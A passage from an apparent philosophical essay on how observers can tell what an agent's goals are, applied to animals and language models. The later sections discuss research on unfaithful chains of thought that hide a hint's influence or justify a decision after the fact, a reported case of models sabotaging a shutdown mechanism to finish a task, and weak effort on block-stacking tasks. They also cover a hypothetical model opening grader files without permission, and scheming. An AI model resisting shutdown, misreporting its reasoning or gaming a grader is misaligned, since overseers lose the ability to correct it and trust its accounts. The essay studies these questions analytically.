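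MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero in these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but an uninformative score is the correct result when every action has the same chance of achieving the end.

The empty maze does raise a problem, which they don't pursue. A hungry mouse might search it carefully because it believes there is cheese somewhere. Getting cheese would be its goal, just as squaring the circle was Hobbes's, but the score would be zero because it depends on what the mouse's actions can achieve. We should instead calculate the score from what the mouse believes its actions can achieve. Ward and colleagues' definition allows for this, though finding out what a mouse believes is much harder than finding out where the cheese is.

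Rajcic and Søgaard's better argument is that no finite series of experiments can settle every detail of a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We can test these possibilities by swapping the piece for another or feeding the mouse first, but we can always add another detail to the description and ask whether the mouse wants that too.

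I don't think this makes goal attributions arbitrary. A buyer's goal needn't settle every detail, such as the name of the Jersey cow, but there is still a fact about whether the buyer wants a cow or a day out at Hereford. Similarly, the coin experiment ruled out one description of the agent's goal, though it left many finer ones open.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that we can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and the paper argues that our choice of principle is arbitrary.

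The thermostat and the rock both fail the test because neither would respond if we changed what an action does. In the paper's defense, requiring a response is itself a choice. But the choice isn't arbitrary if we want to know whether a state is the end in a practical syllogism, because an end has to lead to action through some premise about means. Choosing the test also doesn't determine its result, just as a doctor's decision to measure blood pressure doesn't determine the reading.

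Observers face a more troublesome choice about which variables to include in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this choice. If we left out the cheese, the mouse's position would appear to be its goal. Whether we find an agent at all may depend on whether we look at the thermostat alone or together with its designers. Someone predicting what a trained program will do next week should usually look at the program alone, unless its developers will keep training it.

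The calculations also become much harder when several agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to judge whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated that judgement. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching how such agents behave in realistic simulations instead of calculating a score. This would be more practical, but an observer would still need to change the agents' options during the simulation to identify their goals.

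## Language models that state their reasons

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Developers train some of these models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model asked to find a restaurant for six people might write, "The user wants dinner on Friday. The Italian place takes large groups, so I'll book a table there." This text contains an end, a means-end premise and a decision, which an observer would have to supply for a rat or a chick.

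But the model learned to write this way partly from people's accounts of their own reasoning, and it might produce a plausible account of almost any booking. The text is evidence of a goal only to the extent that the model's actions depend on the end and means the text describes.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can add a hint to a question to check whether a chain of thought leaves out something important. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hints, such as a user's suggestion that a certain answer was right, into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. It also reports that when training made models rely on hints more, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2%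 of the time.

Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures depend on the method used.

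A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

People also skip premises, as Aristotle noticed with the man who doesn't dwell on "I am a man", but that premise is obvious, while the hint is what made the model choose one answer over another. Suppose a student sees option C marked on the teacher's answer sheet, picks C, and then writes half a page of chemistry to support it. The chemistry may be a good argument for C, but he picked C because it was marked on the sheet. Someone who read only the half page would get his premise wrong, and perhaps his end too, since he may have wanted only a good mark.

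Models can give misleading accounts even if nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its reasoning to justify both answers. For example, a model might say yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still weren't entirely faithful.

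### Deciding first and reasoning afterwards

A model may also settle on an action before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied two small models that had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a program that controls a loudspeaker. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity just before the reasoning began. Given one case in which the model later used a tool and one in which it didn't, the probe correctly distinguished them more than 90% of the time.

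This could just mean that the requests were easy to classify. Anybody can predict that a model with a weather tool will use it when asked for tomorrow's weather. So Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the internal activity by adding or subtracting the average difference in activity between cases with and without a tool. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. Adding a pattern taken from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

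When the decision changed, the model's reasoning often changed to justify the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool adjusted the volume. Normally the model reasoned that it couldn't play the song and said so. When the researchers altered its activity, it noted that the request was for music, not volume, but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. Its chain of thought still led from an end to an action, but the researchers had pushed it towards using a tool, and the false premise about the volume tool served to justify doing so.

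On one test, such interference had more effect on one of the models, Qwen3-4B, when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the researchers pushed it towards using tools, they reversed 62% of its decisions if it reasoned first and 29% if it didn't. They kept up the push while the model was writing, though, so the result doesn't show that undisturbed reasoning would fail to correct a bad first inclination.

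Other experiments suggest that some of the reasoning does matter. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how strongly models favoured each possible answer after every step. Typically a model moved between temporary guesses and then settled on one answer with high confidence, often in a single step. The later steps made no difference to that answer. Stopping the reasoning once the model had settled shortened it by up to 55%, with hardly any loss of accuracy. So an observer who wants to know what led to the answer should look at the early steps and may be able to ignore a long and confident ending.

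*Why2Speak* (2026) provides evidence that models sometimes form their explanations while they reason. The models had to state what type of intervention a situation called for, and the researchers examined cases in which the stated type was wrong. Before the original model began reasoning, a probe of its internal activity matched the stated type in 26% of these cases and the correct type in 35%, a difference small enough to be chance. After it finished, the figures were 40% and 20%. In a version trained for accuracy, the probe seemed to match the stated type more often than the correct one even before reasoning began (51% against 20%), though this could also have been chance.

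An early decision doesn't by itself make the stated reason false. A driver who brakes for a child has no time to reason, but she tells the truth when she says she braked to avoid hitting him. This is consistent with Anscombe's claim that a practical syllogism sets out an order in the action, not a mental process. The driver's explanation is true because she wouldn't have braked if the road had been clear. The model's stated reason for setting the volume to 100 fails this test, because the same request led to a different conclusion when nobody interfered with the model.

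A model's written reasoning is more likely to matter when a task is too hard to do without it. Smith and colleagues note that the models of 2025 were much less capable when they couldn't write out their thoughts, and that the most sophisticated examples of deception then known all relied on written reasoning. They think a model's explicit statement that it intends to deceive someone is generally unambiguous evidence. Finding no such statement is weaker evidence of honesty, since a model may deceive without writing about it.

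### Models that resisted being shut down

Researchers can change one premise and see whether a model's conduct changes, whatever the model writes. This method is useful in a dispute about shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in a simulated environment to finish a task. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

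Many people would take this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. But at least two syllogisms fit the behaviour.

| | Survival | Finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| End | to keep running | to complete the maths problems |
| Premise | avoiding the shutdown will keep the model running | avoiding the shutdown will let the model complete them |
| Action | avoiding the shutdown | avoiding the shutdown |

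Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to separate the two in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro request maths problems one at a time and told it to submit all its answers at the end. Along with the third problem, it received a notice that its next request would shut down the machine. The shutdown would prevent it from submitting its answers.

They then varied the instructions and, in one version, the time of the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model complied immediately. The table also gives the results we should expect under each hypothesis, assuming that a desire to survive would be strong enough to override instructions.

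| Version | If survival is the end | If finishing the task is the end | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning about a shutdown | resists | resists | 7% |
| Told beforehand that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | resists | depends on which instruction it puts first | 84% |
| Told that complying matters more than the task | resists | complies | 100% |
| Told this, and also that it will be wiped and replaced | resists even more | complies | 100% |
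| Told to shut down after submitting its answers | resists | complies | 100% |

The last three rows are strong evidence against survival being the end. Once the answers have been submitted, avoiding the shutdown no longer helps to complete the problems, but it would still keep the model running. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these three versions, over 500 runs of each.

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The 7% in the first row therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

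The model might also still resist occasionally, despite the 100% result. If it resisted in 0.3% of runs, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The wording of the instructions matters too. Palisade tried its own clarifications, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that these worked less well than Google DeepMind's. All these results are consistent with a weak preference for survival.

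A reader objected in the comments that the results were still worrying. The model had inferred that it couldn't finish its task if someone turned it off, and it would infer the same about almost any other task. Explicit instructions outweighed this reasoning here, but nobody can write an instruction against every harmful thing that might help with a goal. One of the investigators replied that the model may only have inferred that this shutdown would interfere with this task, which doesn't show that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself.

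Both could accept that the model avoided the shutdown as a means and not as an end, but they disagree about how reassuring this is. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its work will stop resisting when the work is done. That is reassuring if the work is ten maths problems, but less so if it is to run a company for a year.

The model's written reasoning suggested a third possible end. It may have been trying to solve a puzzle that it thought the researchers had set. When it failed to comply without a warning, it wrote in 33% of runs that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. Failures after a warning were fewer, but it wrote this in 89% of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda made good use of the reasoning. They noticed that whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it wrote about finishing its task or saving its progress. They then changed the instructions to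 test whether this explained the failures, instead of relying on the text alone.

### Stacking blocks without enough care

An agent with a goal should usually take the means that it knows about and can easily use. Most tests of language models measure only whether they succeed, which depends on ability as well as effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their score is

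GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the average result the model achieves, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R\* is the result it would achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

In their simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically wrong by about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce this to about 2.5%. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers also gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if its estimates were equally good in the full task.

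Suppose a random tower is 15 cm high on average, and a model can measure well enough to build towers of 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures too badly to build towers higher than 16 cm would get the full score of 1 for the same towers.

The other tasks were harder. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random during this task, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

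Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on some tasks their scores were so near the maximum that they may not have fallen short. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The researchers ruled out longer texts as the explanation.

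Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and noted that the results were unreliable. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then added "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor tower. The model stated a means and then didn't take it, like the woman in Raz's example who says she has resolved to buy a car but won't make an offer.

The model may still have had the goal of building a good tower. More measurements would have helped but weren't strictly necessary, and it may have had another goal that conflicted with taking them. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may train models to keep their output short and finish promptly. In the same way, a man who wants a clean kitchen but also wants to be in bed by ten may leave the oven for another day.

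They also tried changing how much the tower mattered. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This is a little like giving a rat an aversion to the food it has been working for. But a model that had merely learned how unmotivated people write might also do worse after the discouraging message. Even with encouragement, Gemini remained well below what it could have achieved.

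Much more capable models have replaced all eight, so we can learn little about current systems from their scores. The method is still useful because it can reveal a lack of effort that a high success rate would hide. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that success becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as the system becomes more capable, since a system with an unwanted goal may behave helpfully to serve that goal.

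### Systematic and scattered mistakes

Mistakes can be more revealing than successes. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, it may be consistently aiming at something its developers didn't intend. If its wrong answers vary at random, they don't point to any particular goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into these two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

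Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose a model writes a program many times, and we score each attempt 1 if it passes a check and 0 if it fails. The error is the average squared distance of the scores from 1.

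| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, but this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

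The table shows one reason for caution. With a single pass-or-fail check, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing, so a model that fails less often automatically looks more incoherent. This can't fully explain the main result, because longer attempts at the same task were more incoherent than shorter ones even though their average scores were similar.

The division also depends on the target the researchers choose. Suppose a model's only goal is to finish as quickly as possible, and it picks its answers at random. If researchers measure it against the correct answers, much of its error is variance, and it seems to have no goal. Yet it is perfectly consistent in how soon it stops. An observer would make the same mistake if he saw the walker take different routes on ten mornings and concluded that the walker didn't care where he ended up.

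The results are still evidence against certain goals, such as a settled aim of staying on. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, nearly every answer was different. We would expect more agreement from a model with that aim. But Hägele and colleagues warn that their tasks had clear and suitable targets. If developers rewarded a model for the wrong thing in training, its errors might become mostly systematic as it became more capable.

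### When beliefs and goals are both uncertain

We can often work out what an animal believes because we have a fair idea of what it wants. A hungry dog that ignores a bowl of food probably hasn't noticed it. Smith and colleagues argue that language models are harder to interpret because we are unsure about both their goals and their beliefs, and because a short instruction can change their beliefs.

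In one experiment, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They had difficulty getting Gemini to abandon this identity, even when they asked it to stop role-playing. It gave up the role more easily when they had told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, its statement that it was Qwen was a mistake, not a lie.

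In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House after a security breach. When the President asked whether everything was safe, it said yes and described the agent standing to attention, as a novel would. A common test of honesty would count this as lying, but Gemini may have been trying to write a good story. Almost any later request to stop role-playing got it to identify itself as Gemini again.

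Such questions are harder to settle in ordinary conversations, because a model that only produces text has no other conduct to compare with what it says. If a man says he trusts a bridge but takes the long way round, his route gives us reason to doubt him. Observers have more of this kind of evidence about models that write and run programs or use other tools, but they also have more behavior to explain.

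Suppose a model taking a programming test opens the grading program's files without permission. Its goal may be to copy the correct answers or to find out how the grading works. Researchers could rerun the test and give the model the grading rules in advance. If it then leaves the files alone, even though they still contain the answers, its goal was probably to understand the grading. If it still opens them, but stops when the researchers give it the answers instead of the rules, its goal was probably to get the answers.

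Both could also be means to a high mark. To check this, the researchers could guarantee the model full marks whatever it does. If the model still studies the marking program, it has some further interest in the program, unless it doesn't believe the guarantee. The researchers would therefore have to make the guarantee convincing, and ask the model to predict its mark when nothing depends on its answer.

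### The comparison with apes

Researchers call it "scheming" when a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They say the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid these faults.

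A single transcript in which a model writes about escaping its developers leaves doubts similar to those raised by a famous anecdote about Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned some sign language. Near a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, as some people thought, or she may just have signed for the water in front of her and then for the bird. To find out, someone would have had to show her swans on dry land and other birds near water, and record everything she signed.

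Anecdotes are useful in this field because one case can show that a model is capable of something dangerous. A company that learns its model once disabled a safety mechanism has reason to act before anyone knows why the model did it. But readers should also know how many situations the researchers tried before finding the case. The behaviour is probably common if they tried two, but it may be very rare if they tried 10,000.

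Researchers who study language models can also run experiments that the ape researchers couldn't. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, with the model remembering none of the earlier attempts, and then change one sentence. When researchers did this in the shutdown experiments, most of the apparent evidence for a desire to survive disappeared. This supports the complaint that people had read too much into the behaviour, but it also shows that the field can correct the mistake with its own methods.

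### Do language models have goals at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have a goal. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires. On his view, a system made of mindless parts can still be an agent, since people are made of cells that don't think. List builds on Dennett's intentional stance, but his account of free will also requires that an agent's beliefs and desires make a difference to what it does. He leaves open whether any current system meets his conditions.

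In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn of "linguistic pareidolia", which is seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. People attributed understanding even to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that this impression soon disappears in conversation with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that long conversations can make current models less accurate too. Even if the impression did persist, this might only mean that the newer programs produce a stronger illusion.

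This answer is right about conversation, because a program that imitates people well will sound as if it has goals whether or not it does. It is weaker against experiments that change a premise. In the shutdown study, the attribution "it is trying to finish the maths problems" predicted what the model would do after submitting its answers, and the prediction didn't depend on how human the model sounded.

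Freire and colleagues themselves allow for an "agentic tool", a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence but needn't have human-like intentions or moral responsibility. List would probably attribute more to such a system. On either view, we can say that Gemini was trying to finish its problems, but we need experiments to find out whether it was trying to do anything else.

That goal came from the user who set the problems, but a goal can come from someone else and still be the agent's own, as with the girl whose parents made her start the violin. A model's goal may last only until the end of a conversation, after which the same model can take on an incompatible one for someone else. It is therefore risky to speak of a single goal that a language model has in everything it does. The model can still have a goal for the length of one task, just as the man who forgot his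 biscuit wanted it while he was reaching for it.
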